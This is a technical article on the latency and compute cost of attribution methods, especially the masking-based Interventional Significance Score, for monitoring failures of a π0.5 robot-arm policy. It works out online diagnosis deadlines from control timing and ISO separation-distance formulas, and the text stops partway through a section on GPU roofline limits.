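# The computing cost of attribution methods in robot safety monitoring, online and offline

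## What a robot monitor does and where attribution fits in

Attribution methods estimate which parts of a robot's camera images caused its control software to choose a particular action. Engineers use them in safety monitoring, which means checking a robot's behaviour for signs of failure, because a robot that reaches for the wrong place may be responding to a reflection or the texture of a wall. The most direct methods are slow because they hide parts of the image and run the software again many times. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed about five seconds to attribute one decision of a robot arm that receives a new command every 50 milliseconds.

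### How the arm turns images into motion

Zhang and colleagues worked with a simulated arm and 41 manipulation tasks, including closing a jar. Three cameras filmed the scene from the front, from overhead and from the arm's wrist. After training on recorded demonstrations, the arm closed the jar in 87% of trials, which leaves a monitor to deal with failures in roughly one trial in eight.

The arm's policy, the program that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses, is $\pi_{0.5}$. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its design is based on an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) described in *$\pi_0$*. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) finds that modern VLAs generally have the same three parts: an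 image encoder, a language model and an action generator.

The image encoder cuts each picture into a grid of patches and turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can process. With a grid of 16 by 16 patches and three cameras, the jar scene becomes 768 image tokens. The language model combines these with the instruction's tokens through attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of information from the others. This lets the word "jar" influence the tokens for the patches where the jar is.

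The action generator is a smaller network that reads the result. It starts from a list of random numbers with the shape of a series of robot commands, and corrects the list step by step until it is a usable movement. Black and colleagues write one correction as

$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\,\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}),$$

where $\mathbf{A}^{\tau}$ is the partly refined list, $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation (images, instruction and joint positions) and $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ is the direction of correction that the network predicts. The variable $\tau$ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished list. With $\delta = 0.1$ this takes ten steps. The detour through noise, a technique called flow matching, has a practical reason. There may be several good ways to grip a lid, and a network that outputs one best guess tends towards their average, which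 can be a bad grip. The design is still current. The successor model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) keeps it with a larger action generator, and *CogACT2* (2026), from November 2026, also refines a noisy list of actions.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. To turn camera images into commands, a complete forward pass of $\pi_{0.5}$ runs the encoder and the language model once, then runs the action generator for ten rounds, all of which reuse the processed images. Each complete pass starts from fresh noise, so two passes on identical images can produce different actions. Comparing two passes therefore requires holding the noise fixed or averaging over it.

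This set-up has three time scales that are easy to mix up. The arm runs at 20 Hz, so a control step, the interval at which it receives a new command, lasts 50 milliseconds. Each command consists of seven joint angles and an instruction to open or close the gripper. A forward pass produces an action chunk, here a sequence of 16 future commands. The arm executes the first eight and discards the rest, and then the policy runs again. The replanning interval, the time between two runs of the policy, is therefore eight control steps, or 0.4 seconds. New camera images arrive at every control step, but the policy uses only those available when it runs. If something knocks the jar aside just after that, the arm keeps following commands based on the old images for most of the 0.4 seconds.

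According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), a long replanning interval makes the robot slower to respond to new information, while a short one can make its motion jerky because consecutive chunks may follow different ways of doing the task. Black and colleagues let their 20 Hz arms execute 16 actions (0.8 seconds) before replanning, and their 50 Hz robots 25 actions (0.5 seconds). A robot controlled at 50 Hz may therefore base its decisions on new images only twice a second.

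### Detection, diagnosis and intervention

In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot that tries to grasp a cup and misses. They point out that a miss shows what happened but not why. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the command may have come too late. Detecting the miss, explaining it and responding to it are separate tasks.

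Detection means noticing that something is going wrong. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives a definition that fits most detectors. A monitor is a function $s(\tau_t)$ that turns everything observed and done up to time $t$ into a single number, higher the more the episode departs from successful ones. The alarm goes off at the first moment the number exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

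A good score separates failures from successes early. Researchers compute such scores from different kinds of information. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether successive action chunks agree and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Other detectors use the policy's internal activations, as Yang and Mokalla do in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. But a single score, even one that predicts failure well, doesn't show which camera, object or component is at fault.

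Attribution is one tool for diagnosing why the robot missed the lid. It can test whether the policy was relying on the wrong part of the image. It doesn't help with other explanations, such as a late command, which shows up in timestamps, or excessive force, which shows up in force sensor readings. An attribution map can look normal even when the gripper is badly calibrated.

Intervention means changing the robot's behaviour by altering a command, stopping, backing off and trying again, or handing control to a person. Gao and colleagues distinguish reaching a safe state from getting the task back on track, and note that stopping is not always safe. For example, cutting the power to an arm may make it drop what it is holding.

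Detecting a failure does not guarantee recovering from it. In a packing task on a real robot, the system in *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures (83%), and 13 of the 15 attempted recoveries worked, so the robot overcame 72% of its failures. RoboMonitor triggers predefined recoveries without attributing the failure to any part of the image, which raises the question of what a diagnosis would change if attribution were added to a running robot. *RESCUE* (2026) applies a similar test to alarms and does not treat a correct prediction of failure as sufficient. It restores the robot and its policy to a saved state and compares the consequences of different interventions from there.

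By the same standard, a diagnosis during operation is worth its computing time only when different causes call for different responses. The jar is a plausible example. If the lid slipped, a second attempt is reasonable. But if the policy was relying on a reflection on the table, a second attempt under the same light will probably fail in the same way, so it would be better to call an operator.

### Online and offline use

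Attribution is used online if the result has to arrive in time to change what the robot does, and offline if it does not. The computer does not have to be on the robot for the use to be online. Black and colleagues ran their mobile robot's policy on a separate machine over Wi-Fi, and that was still online use. Li and colleagues warn that in situations that unfold within milliseconds, a safety measure that adds delay can make a correct decision worthless.

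Attribution can be used offline both before release and after an incident. Before release, engineers can check on recorded or simulated episodes whether the policy relies on the lid and the gripper or on the background. After an incident, investigators can use the logged images from the seconds before the failure to examine what drove the action. Both analyses can be done without the robot, using the images, the instruction, the joint readings and a copy of the network, and the computation may take all night. Zhang and colleagues place their own method in this offline category.

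Gao and colleagues point out that logs cannot show how the scene would have developed under other actions. This limits attribution as well. If an investigator hides the lid in a logged image and the policy's action changes, the next logged image is still the one that followed the original action. Offline attribution on logs therefore explains decisions one at a time. Finding out whether a dependence on the background would have ruined the whole attempt requires simulation or a real trial.

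The two uses need different measures of speed. Latency is the time until one result is ready, and throughput is the number of results finished per second. The two can change by very different amounts. Gao and colleagues cite OpenVLA-OFT, a reworked version of the policy OpenVLA that generates a whole action chunk in parallel. Its latency is about a third of the original's, while its throughput in actions per second is 26 times as high, because every request returns many actions. Throughput matters to an engineer with a month of logs to analyse, since it determines how much computing time the job takes. Only latency matters for the arm above the jar, because a graphics processor may get through a great many masked images per second and still not have finished the one diagnosis the arm needs.

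### What attribution methods compute

An attribution gives each region of the input a score for how much it influenced the robot's action. The scores form a heat map when laid over the camera image. The main families of attribution methods differ in the evidence they use to estimate influence.

Attention weights are the evidence that takes the least computation to obtain. The network already computes them to set how much information each token takes from the others, so reading them out requires only the forward pass the robot has to make anyway. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights in the image encoder's last layer over the parallel attention units and scored patch $i$ by the total weight it received from all patches, $S_i = \sum_j \bar{A}_{j,i}$. A high score shows that information from the patch flowed onward at that layer, but later layers may still discard it. The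 encoder also processes the images before they are combined with the instruction, so the same images produce the same map whatever the robot is told to do.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured attention at a more informative point, from the action generator back to the image patches. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object about 63% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 96% of the time for OpenVLA. Yet $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 93.5% of the episodes and OpenVLA 58%. The two networks are built differently, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that a network with well-placed attention will perform well.

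Gradients provide another kind of evidence. A backward pass runs through the network from output to input and applies the chain rule of calculus at each layer. It computes the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ of one chosen output number $f$, such as the angle of one joint, with respect to every input value $x_i$ at once. A large derivative means that a very small change in that pixel would move the joint noticeably. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score the whole image. However, the derivative describes the policy's response to a slight brightening of the lid, which may differ from its response to the lid's disappearance.

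Masking-based attribution makes the lid disappear. It hides a region, reruns the policy and measures how far the action moves. In the simplest form the score of a region $R$ is

$$S(R) = \lVert \pi(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}) - \pi(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ is the action chunk for the original images and $\pi(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R})$ the chunk with $R$ hidden. Each masked version of the images costs a forward pass. Hiding one region at a time also has a blind spot. If both the wrist camera and the overhead camera show the lid, the policy may recover its position from one when the other is blurred, and both views of the lid score low although the arm is steering by it. Masks that hide several regions at once reduce the problem.

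Researchers call this approach causal because it involves intervening on the images. In recorded episodes the lid and its shadow move together, so observation alone cannot show which of them the policy follows. An experimenter can find out by removing the shadow and leaving the lid. Zhang and colleagues express the difference between observing and intervening in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(a \mid V)$ is the distribution of actions given images as they occur, and $P(a \mid do(V := \mathcal{T}(V)))$ is the distribution after an experimenter alters the images by a transformation $\mathcal{T}$.

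Some evidence suggests that the extra computation produces a better map. Zhang and colleagues altered irrelevant parts of the scene in 1,000 episodes and checked whether larger changes in the action went with larger changes in the map. For their Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which averages action changes over many random masks, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the alteration. Attention weights did worse, at between 0.49 and 0.64, but were still useful. The test somewhat favours ISS, because it judges maps against changes in the action and ISS is itself calculated from such changes.

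Masking can also show how an input affects a whole attempt at a task. When Shi and colleagues painted the target object out of the camera images, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell by about 76 percentage points on average. They also cut off the action generator from the image tokens inside the network, and success on four groups of LIBERO tasks dropped to between 0 and 4%. Cutting it off from the instruction instead did little harm on three of the four. The images are therefore the right input to examine for this policy.

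Such results hold only for the intervention that produced them. Shi and colleagues caution that a failure they induce by blocking a pathway differs from one that arises naturally in unfamiliar surroundings. The same caution applies to masks, because a blurred square is itself an unusual input and part of the measured change may be a response to the blur. Most importantly, masking tests how the policy depends on the image, not what causes events in the world. If hiding the lid changes the action, then $\pi_{0.5}$ was using the lid to choose that action, but the lid may still have slipped because it was wet.

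## Setting the time limit for an online diagnosis

The time limit for an online diagnosis depends on the robot's timing, its speed and what the result is meant to change, so an engineer can work out the limit before choosing an attribution method. For the $\pi_{0.5}$ arm that closes the jar, a diagnosis could block the next command, alter the next plan or halt the arm before it hits something, and each of these uses has its own deadline.

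### The next command and the next plan

To block the next command, a monitor has to finish within one control step, which is 50 ms at 20 Hz. Zhang and colleagues measured 79 ms for one ordinary run of $\pi_{0.5}$, so a method that needs even one extra run of the policy is too slow.

Action chunks relax this limit for some commands. Once a chunk is ready, the monitor knows all eight commands the arm will execute, and command $j$ goes to the motors $(j-1) \times 50$ ms after the first. A check that starts when the chunk is ready has no time to finish before the first command, but it has 350 ms before the eighth. If the check takes 120 ms, it is too late for the first three commands but can still block the other five. Holding back the whole chunk until the check finishes would cover all eight but would add a pause before every chunk.

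A diagnosis meant to change the next plan, for example by hiding a misleading reflection from the policy, has to be ready when the policy's next run begins. With eight control steps between runs, that allows 400 ms, assuming the arm stands still while the policy computes. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes these pauses on a real robot, where a 20 Hz arm stops for three control steps after every eight if one run of $\pi_{0.5}$ takes about 150 ms. To avoid the pauses, the policy has to start its next run while the arm is still executing old commands. A run of 79 ms rounds up to two control steps, so it has to start 100 ms early, which leaves 300 ms for the diagnosis.

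The Interventional Significance Score takes about 5.2 seconds, so it misses both deadlines. In that time the arm would execute 104 commands and go through 13 plans.

### The time before harm

The third deadline depends on how far the arm is from something it could damage. Suppose the gripper is at distance $D$ from an obstacle and moves towards it at speed $v$. It needs a distance $d_{\text{stop}}$ to brake, and the engineer wants to keep a margin $m$. The time left for everything that happens before braking is

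$$t_{\text{harm}} = \frac{D - d_{\text{stop}} - m}{v}.$$

Zhang and colleagues worked in a simulator, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and the obstacle is 20 cm away, with a stopping distance of 2 cm and a margin of 3 cm, the arm has to start braking within 600 ms. Doubling the speed cuts this to 180 ms, because the stopping distance quadruples under constant braking and the arm covers the remaining distance twice as fast.

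The same calculation gives the distance travelled during any delay. The table also includes a person walking at 1.6 m/s, since people can move during the delay too.

| Delay | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One control step (50 ms) | 1.3 cm | 8 cm |
| One run of the policy (79 ms) | 2 cm | 13 cm |
| One replanning interval (400 ms) | 10 cm | 64 cm |
| One ISS diagnosis (5.18 s) | 1.3 m | 8.3 m |

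At this speed, the simulated Franka arm travels 1.3 m during a five-second diagnosis, which is farther than it can reach from its base. By the time the diagnosis is ready, the arm has either hit the obstacle or moved on to another part of the task.

### Separation distances in the safety standards

Where people could be hurt, standards prescribe how to do this calculation. The general rule for machinery is in ISO 13855, whose current edition ISO (2024) published in November 2024. It defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the hazard. The distance has to be long enough that nobody can reach the hazard before the dangerous motion stops. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula as

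$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$K$ is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking or 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. These speeds do not cover people who run, jump or fall. $T$ is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. It includes the control system's reaction time, the braking time and a tolerance. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can get past the device before the device reacts, and $Z$ covers further uncertainties such as measurement error or weakening brakes.

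When the hazard itself moves and the person's direction of approach is unknown, the 2024 edition adds a term for the machine's own travel:

$$S_M = v_0 T - \frac{d}{2} t_m^2 + \frac{a}{2} t_{SRP/CS}^2.$$

Here $v_0$ is the machine's starting speed and $d$ its deceleration over the braking time $t_m$. The last part allows for the machine accelerating at rate $a$ during the time $t_{SRP/CS}$ that the control system takes to react.

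Robots have a standard of their own, ISO 10218-2, which takes precedence over the general one where the two differ. In the current edition, ISO (2025) incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A mandatory annex now covers the separation distance for robots that slow down or stop as a person comes closer, and an engineer has to take the binding formula from there. The formula in the former specification, as *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives it, is still helpful because it splits the distance by cause:

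$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Computing time adds to the required distance through $S_h$ and $S_r$. If the robot had to wait for a diagnosis before braking, each second of waiting would add 1.6 m for the person's movement and 0.25 m for the arm's. Waiting for ISS would add 9.6 m in total. The device that protects people should therefore stop the arm without waiting for an explanation, and the deadlines for attribution concern damage to the jar, the table and the task.

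### Command rate and perception rate

Since all the commands in a chunk come from the same images, the command rate says little about how quickly a robot reacts. Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EndoVLA-OOV*, keep the two rates apart. They adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ to steer a robotic endoscope and timed several policies over 300 runs each. If one run takes $T_{\text{infer}}$ seconds and produces $H$ commands, then

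$$A = \frac{1}{T_{\text{infer}}}, \qquad B = A \times H.$$

$A$ is the perception rate, the number of fresh inputs the policy can process per second, and $B$ is the highest command rate that its output could support. The baseline version of $\pi_{0.5}$ took 63.8 ms per run and produced 20 commands each time, which gives 15.7 inputs and 314 commands per second. OpenVLA, which produces one command per run, processed 5.2 inputs and produced 5.2 commands per second. The command rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ is 60 times that of OpenVLA, but its perception rate is three times as high. The endoscope's motors accept only 20 commands per second.

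How often a policy uses new images also depends on its schedule. The jar-closing policy could run 12.7 times per second but runs only 2.5 times per second. Its response to a sudden change can therefore take up to 479 ms, which is the full replanning interval of 400 ms plus the 79 ms of the next run. Ng and colleagues instead start each run as soon as the last one ends, and each new chunk replaces what remains of the old one. Their own model takes about 70 ms per run, so the endoscope executes only one or two commands from each chunk of 20.

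Chunking reduces the number of diagnoses a monitor must make but does not extend the deadline for each one. One attribution per policy run covers every command in the chunk, so the jar-closing arm needs at most 2.5 attributions per second. Each attribution must still finish before the commands it covers are sent to the motors.

### Asynchronous running and the age of a result

Engineers often run slow computations asynchronously, starting new work before the previous result has arrived, which produces more results per second but doesn't make any of them more recent. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the effect for $\pi_0$ running in a distant data centre that the robot reaches over a 4G connection. Each command arrives 273 ms after the camera images it is based on. A robot that waits for each command before sending new images gets 3.7 commands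 per second. If it keeps sending, one set of images can travel while the processor works on another, and the rate rises to 50.5 per second. Each command is still based on images taken 273 ms earlier, and an arm at 0.25 m/s moves about 7 cm in that time.

These figures come from a model that assumes ideal use of the hardware. Jiang and colleagues found that a carefully tuned real system reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed, so actual delays would be somewhat longer. The model also predicts no gain in throughput when the policy runs on the robot, because there is no network transfer to overlap with the computation.

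Thirteen processors, each starting an ISS diagnosis in turn, could deliver an attribution heat map every 400 ms. The arm would have one map for every plan, but each map would describe a plan made more than five seconds earlier.

A monitor therefore has to record when the cameras took the images used for each result, and check whether the commands that result refers to are still queued. Chen shows that errors in this kind of tracking can make a robot fail. Running an existing speed-up method asynchronously reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s successes from 45 to 20 in 50 test episodes, because the software miscounted how much of each plan the arm had already carried out. With the same speeds and a correct count, the successes rose to 47.

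### Slow runs and shared processors

A monitor must meet its deadline on every run, so its average running time is a poor guide to whether it will. For example, a check that takes 40 ms in 99 runs out of 100 and 200 ms in the other has an average of 41.6 ms, which is within the 50 ms control step of a robot that runs 20 checks per second. But about once every five seconds the check will be late, and the delay could come at a dangerous moment.

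The standards use worst cases for this reason. ISO defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum, and according to Pilz, engineers measuring the overall response time have to use the highest of ten values. Ten measurements may be enough for a brake that behaves much the same each time. But if one software run in 100 is slow, ten measurements have a 90% chance of including no slow runs, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one. Ng and colleagues made 300 runs per policy, but they report the mean, which is more suitable for comparing models than for setting a deadline.

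Splitting a diagnosis across several machines can make slow runs more of a problem. A score that needs 100 masked runs is complete only when the last one finishes. If each run has a 1% chance of being slow, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) that at least one is slow.

A monitor can also delay the policy. The jar-closing policy uses its processor for 79 ms out of every 400 ms, which leaves 321 ms for a monitor on the same processor. If the monitor ran only in these gaps and lost no time stopping and starting, an ISS diagnosis would take about 6.5 seconds. In practice, it is hard to fit the monitor's work exactly into the gaps. A 200 ms batch of masked images that starts just before the policy is due to run can delay the policy by four control steps, unless the software can interrupt the batch.

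Running both at once still creates a conflict because they compete for the same hardware. Jiang and colleagues estimate the time for each operation as either the time the processor needs for the arithmetic or the time it needs to move data to and from memory, whichever is longer. By this estimate, moving data takes longer for all three parts of $\pi_0$ on Jetson Thor, a processor designed to be built into robots. Masked runs of the same network would use the same memory connection, so both jobs should slow down, though Jiang and colleagues did not measure this. Chen reports a related slowdown from a technique that adds guidance calculations to each run to make successive chunks agree, which made runs about 1.8 times as long. If a monitor slowed the jar-closing policy as much, a run would take 142 ms and occupy three control steps instead of two.

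The effect of a late plan depends on the robot. An arm that waits for its next chunk stands still. The endoscope of Ng and colleagues keeps its last velocity until new commands arrive, so a delay keeps it moving in a direction that the policy might already have corrected.

### From purpose to milliseconds

An engineer can turn all this into a number in four steps.

1. Decide what the result will trigger, and find the last moment at which that response still works.
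2. Count back from there to the moment when the diagnosis can start. If it needs the policy's original action for comparison, it cannot start before the policy has finished.
3. Subtract the other delays on the way, such as reading the camera, transferring data, waiting in a queue and starting the motors.
4. Compare what is left with the slowest run out of several hundred, measured on the real hardware while the policy is running.

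For the jar-closing arm, with 10 ms assumed for the other delays, the first three steps give these limits:

| Purpose | Last useful moment | Time for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Veto an action | The next control step, 50 ms away | 40 ms |
| Change the next plan | The start of the next run, 300 ms after the chunk is ready | 290 ms |
| Stop the task | The last chance to brake, 600 ms after the image | 510 ms, after 79 ms for the policy's own run |
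| Inform an operator | The end of a 30-second halt, of which the operator needs 20 seconds | 10,000 ms |

The limit for stopping the task changes with speed and distance, so the engineer should calculate it for the fastest motion near the closest obstacle. If a separate detector has to raise the alarm first, the engineer should also subtract its running time. The operator's limit applies only if the arm has already stopped safely. If the arm is still moving, the operator's reaction time has to fit within the 600 ms too, and a person can hardly read a heat map and respond that fast.

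The monitor also needs a rule for what happens when a diagnosis isn't finished in time. When the monitor can veto commands, the engineer has to decide in advance whether an unchecked command goes through or the arm holds its position, depending on whether holding still is safe at that point in the task. A late result should not trigger any action, but the monitor can log it for offline analysis.

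## What masking-based attribution costs

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) takes about 5.2 seconds per diagnosis because it runs the policy 100 times on altered copies of the same camera images. Of the time limits for the jar-closing arm, it meets only the ten-second limit for informing an operator once the arm has stopped. Some of the delay is inherent in the method, but much of it depends on the hardware and software.

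### How ISS scores an image

For a single moment in an episode, ISS goes through these steps:

1. Run the policy on the original images $V$ and store the resulting action chunk $a^*$.
2. Lay a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the picture and keep each cell with probability $p = 0.3$. Enlarging this grid to the size of the picture gives a mask $m_k$, which is 1 in the visible parts and 0 in the hidden ones.
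3. Fill the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the same picture, which removes detail but keeps the local colours: $\tilde{V}_k = V \odot m_k + V^{\text{blur}} \odot (1 - m_k)$.
4. Run the policy on the mixed picture and compute the squared change in the action, $\delta_k = \lVert \pi(\tilde{V}_k) - a^* \rVert^2$.
5. Add $\delta_k$ to the score of every cell that the mask hides.
6. After $N = 100$ masks, divide each cell's total by $N(1-p) = 70$, the number of masks expected to hide it.

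The score of cell $i$ is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{ISS}}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(1 - m_{k,i}\right) \lVert \pi(\tilde{V}_k) - a^* \rVert^2 .$$

One table by Zhang and colleagues labels $p$ the mask ratio, but in their formulas it is the probability of keeping a cell, so a typical mask hides about 34 of the 49 cells.

The formula estimates the average change in the action when a mask hides cell $i$ and a random selection of the other cells. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased. A mask hides the cell with probability $1-p$, so the sum has $N(1-p)$ non-zero terms on average, and dividing by that number gives the average change. An estimate from 100 masks still has some random error.

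The scores are only good for ranking cells, because a cell the policy ignores can still score well above zero. Suppose the policy uses only the cell with the lid, and the action changes by 0.05 whenever a mask hides that cell. The lid cell then scores 0.05. A cell showing bare wall scores 0.035, because 70% of the masks that hide it also hide the lid.

Squaring the change in the action is a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues define ISS through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the policy's possible actions form a single bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu$, the divergence reduces to

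$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 ,$$

so the squared change ranks regions in the same order. The assumption fails when there are several good actions. If hiding a patch of wall tips the policy from gripping the lid on the left to gripping it on the right, the wall gets a high score even though both grips would work. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters for $\pi_{0.5}$, whose action generator can represent several alternatives.

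For a whole episode of $T$ camera frames, ISS analyses every $s$-th frame and fills the gaps by blending the two nearest heat maps. The computing time grows as

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\lceil T/s \rceil \cdot N \cdot C_\pi\right),$$

where $C_\pi$ is the cost of one run of the policy. A ten-second attempt at the jar has 200 frames, and analysing all of them would take about 17 minutes. Analysing every eighth frame takes just over two minutes and loses nothing for this arm, provided those are the frames on which the policy runs, since the policy never uses the others. Skipping frames reduces the total work but does not make any single diagnosis arrive sooner.

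### From heat map to a single number

A monitor that is supposed to trigger a response needs a number it can compare with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues derive one by sorting the picture into three kinds of region: the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, such as wall colours, reflections and unrelated objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential regions that fall into this irrelevant remainder:

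$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lvert \mathcal{H}^{(k)} \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}} \rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{H}^{(k)} \rvert}\right].$$

$\mathcal{H}^{(k)}$ contains the highest-scoring regions that together hold $k$% of the total score, and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ contains the irrelevant regions. If $\mathcal{H}^{(10)}$ contains 20 regions and five of them lie on the wall, NMR@10 is 0.25.

Computing NMR requires segmenting every analysed frame, which means labelling each part of the picture. This is easy in simulation, because the simulator can output which object each pixel belongs to. Zhang and colleagues replayed all episodes to get exact labels for the three cameras. A real robot would need a separate segmentation network, which would also have to identify what is relevant to the current instruction. The network's errors would directly affect NMR, and its running time would add to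 the 5.2 seconds.

NMR can differ a lot between cameras. When Zhang and colleagues warped irrelevant parts of the jar scene, NMR@10 was 0.06 for the wrist camera, 0.38 for the overhead camera and 0.56 for the front camera. With one threshold for all three, the front camera could trigger an alarm while the wrist camera's map looked fine.

### What the extra runs buy

Zhang and colleagues evaluated 41 tasks, each with five random seeds and 25 trials per seed, and found that tasks with a higher NMR tended to have a lower success rate. The correlation between NMR@10 and success was -0.77, so NMR@10 statistically accounts for about 59% (0.77²) of the variation in success.

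That relationship is strong, but it may well be weaker elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $k$ and chose 10 because it gave the strongest correlation on the same data. The five seeds also add little independent evidence, since many tasks' success rates barely change between them (84 to 88% for the jar). The policy also succeeded in 59% of trials on tasks from its training and 24% on new ones. Unfamiliar tasks may raise NMR and cause failures for separate reasons, which would produce a correlation even if the distraction did no harm.

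A more basic limitation for online use is that the correlation compares tasks with each other, whereas a monitor above the jar has to detect whether the current attempt is going wrong. NMR could be very good at identifying difficult tasks and still be poor at picking out the one attempt in eight that fails.

In the test of whether heat maps change along with the action, the 100 runs of ISS raise the correlation by about 0.15 over attention weights. Across the three kinds of alteration, ISS reached 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, while attention reached 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56. A third method, which scores each patch by the length of its feature vector in the image encoder, reached 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40. One of the alterations covers irrelevant areas with blurred patches made the same way as the ISS masks, which may give ISS some advantage there.

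Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to irrelevant areas in 200 episodes, chosen because the noise hardly changed the policy's action. A good heat map should stay the same in these episodes. The similarity between the maps before and after adding noise was 0.995 for ISS and 0.959 for attention, where 1 means an identical pattern. The attention map takes less computation and might be enough for a monitor that needs only a rough indication of which areas the policy uses.

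### Fifty-two milliseconds per mask

For ISS, Zhang and colleagues used batching, which means that the processor handles several masked images together. The total times include making the masks on the computer's main processor, and the last column compares them with the 79 ms of an ordinary run:

| Masks | Total time | Time per mask | Compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.59 s | 51.8 ms | 33 times |
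| 100 | 5.18 s | 51.8 ms | 66 times |
| 150 | 7.77 s | 51.8 ms | 99 times |
| 200 | 10.36 s | 51.8 ms | 132 times |

The time per mask is the same in every row, so any start-up time is small. Masking a larger share of the picture doesn't change the time per mask either, because the policy does the same computation on blurred and sharp patches.

Each mask takes 51.8 ms, which is too long for a 50 ms control step. The jar-closing policy leaves its processor free for 321 ms of each 400 ms replanning interval, which is enough for six masks if a batch of six is as efficient per mask as a batch of 50. If each masked run took as long as an ordinary one, only four would fit.

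*Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that suggest a similar amount of spare capacity. A graphics processor serving one robot was typically idle more than 80% of the time while the robot carried out its commands. The paper estimates that five to ten robots could take turns on one processor. A masked run needs about as much computing as a request from another robot, so the same idle time would allow a handful of masks per plan.

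Preparing the masks in advance would save some time, since they do not depend on the picture. Zhang and colleagues do not report separately how long mask preparation takes. They name the processor used for training (a 96 GB RTX 6000) but not the one used for the timings, which makes their 79 ms harder to compare with other groups' results.

### The comparison with exhaustive masking

Zhang and colleagues present ISS as much faster than exhaustive masking, which hides every region in turn. With three cameras and 16 by 16 patches per picture, exhaustive masking takes 768 runs. At 51.8 ms each, that is about 40 seconds, and ISS cuts this time by 87%.

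However, this compares a fine map with a coarse one. ISS draws its masks on a 7 by 7 grid, so hiding each cell separately in each of the three cameras' pictures would take 147 runs, or 7.6 seconds. At this resolution, ISS with 100 masks takes about a third less time than the exhaustive method, and with 150 masks it takes slightly more. An engineer who doesn't need to know which camera matters could hide the same cell in all three pictures at once, which takes 49 runs and 2.5 seconds.

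A better argument for random masks is that they hide many cells at once, so they often hide a lid in both views when two cameras show it. Trying every combination of cells is impossible, since even a single picture has $2^{49}$ of them, or more than 500 trillion. ISS tests a sample of these combinations, while masking cells one at a time never tests the effect of hiding several together.

The coarse grid also limits the map's detail. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for this family of policies, each cell is 32 pixels wide and covers about five patches. If the lid and its shadow fall into the same cell in the overhead picture, the map cannot show which one the policy follows. A finer grid would not slow down the individual runs, but ISS would have to score many more cells from the same 100 results.

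### Why batching saves only a third

Handling the masks in batches cut the time per run from 79 to 51.8 ms, a saving of 34%. That is surprisingly little, because graphics processors are built to do many things at once. The explanation lies in the roofline model, the rule by which Jiang and colleagues time each operation by its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever takes longer:

$$T_o = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}_o}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}, \frac{\text{Bytes}_o}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

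FLOPs are the individual additions and multiplications in operation $o$. The arithmetic intensity of $o$ is the number of FLOPs divided by the number of bytes the processor has to move. Each processor has a balance point, the intensity at which arithmetic and data movement take equally long. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers, can do 165 trillion FLOPs and move about one trillion bytes per second, so its balance point is about 164 FLOPs per byte. Data movement limits the speed of operations below the balance point, and arithmetic limits the speed of those above it.

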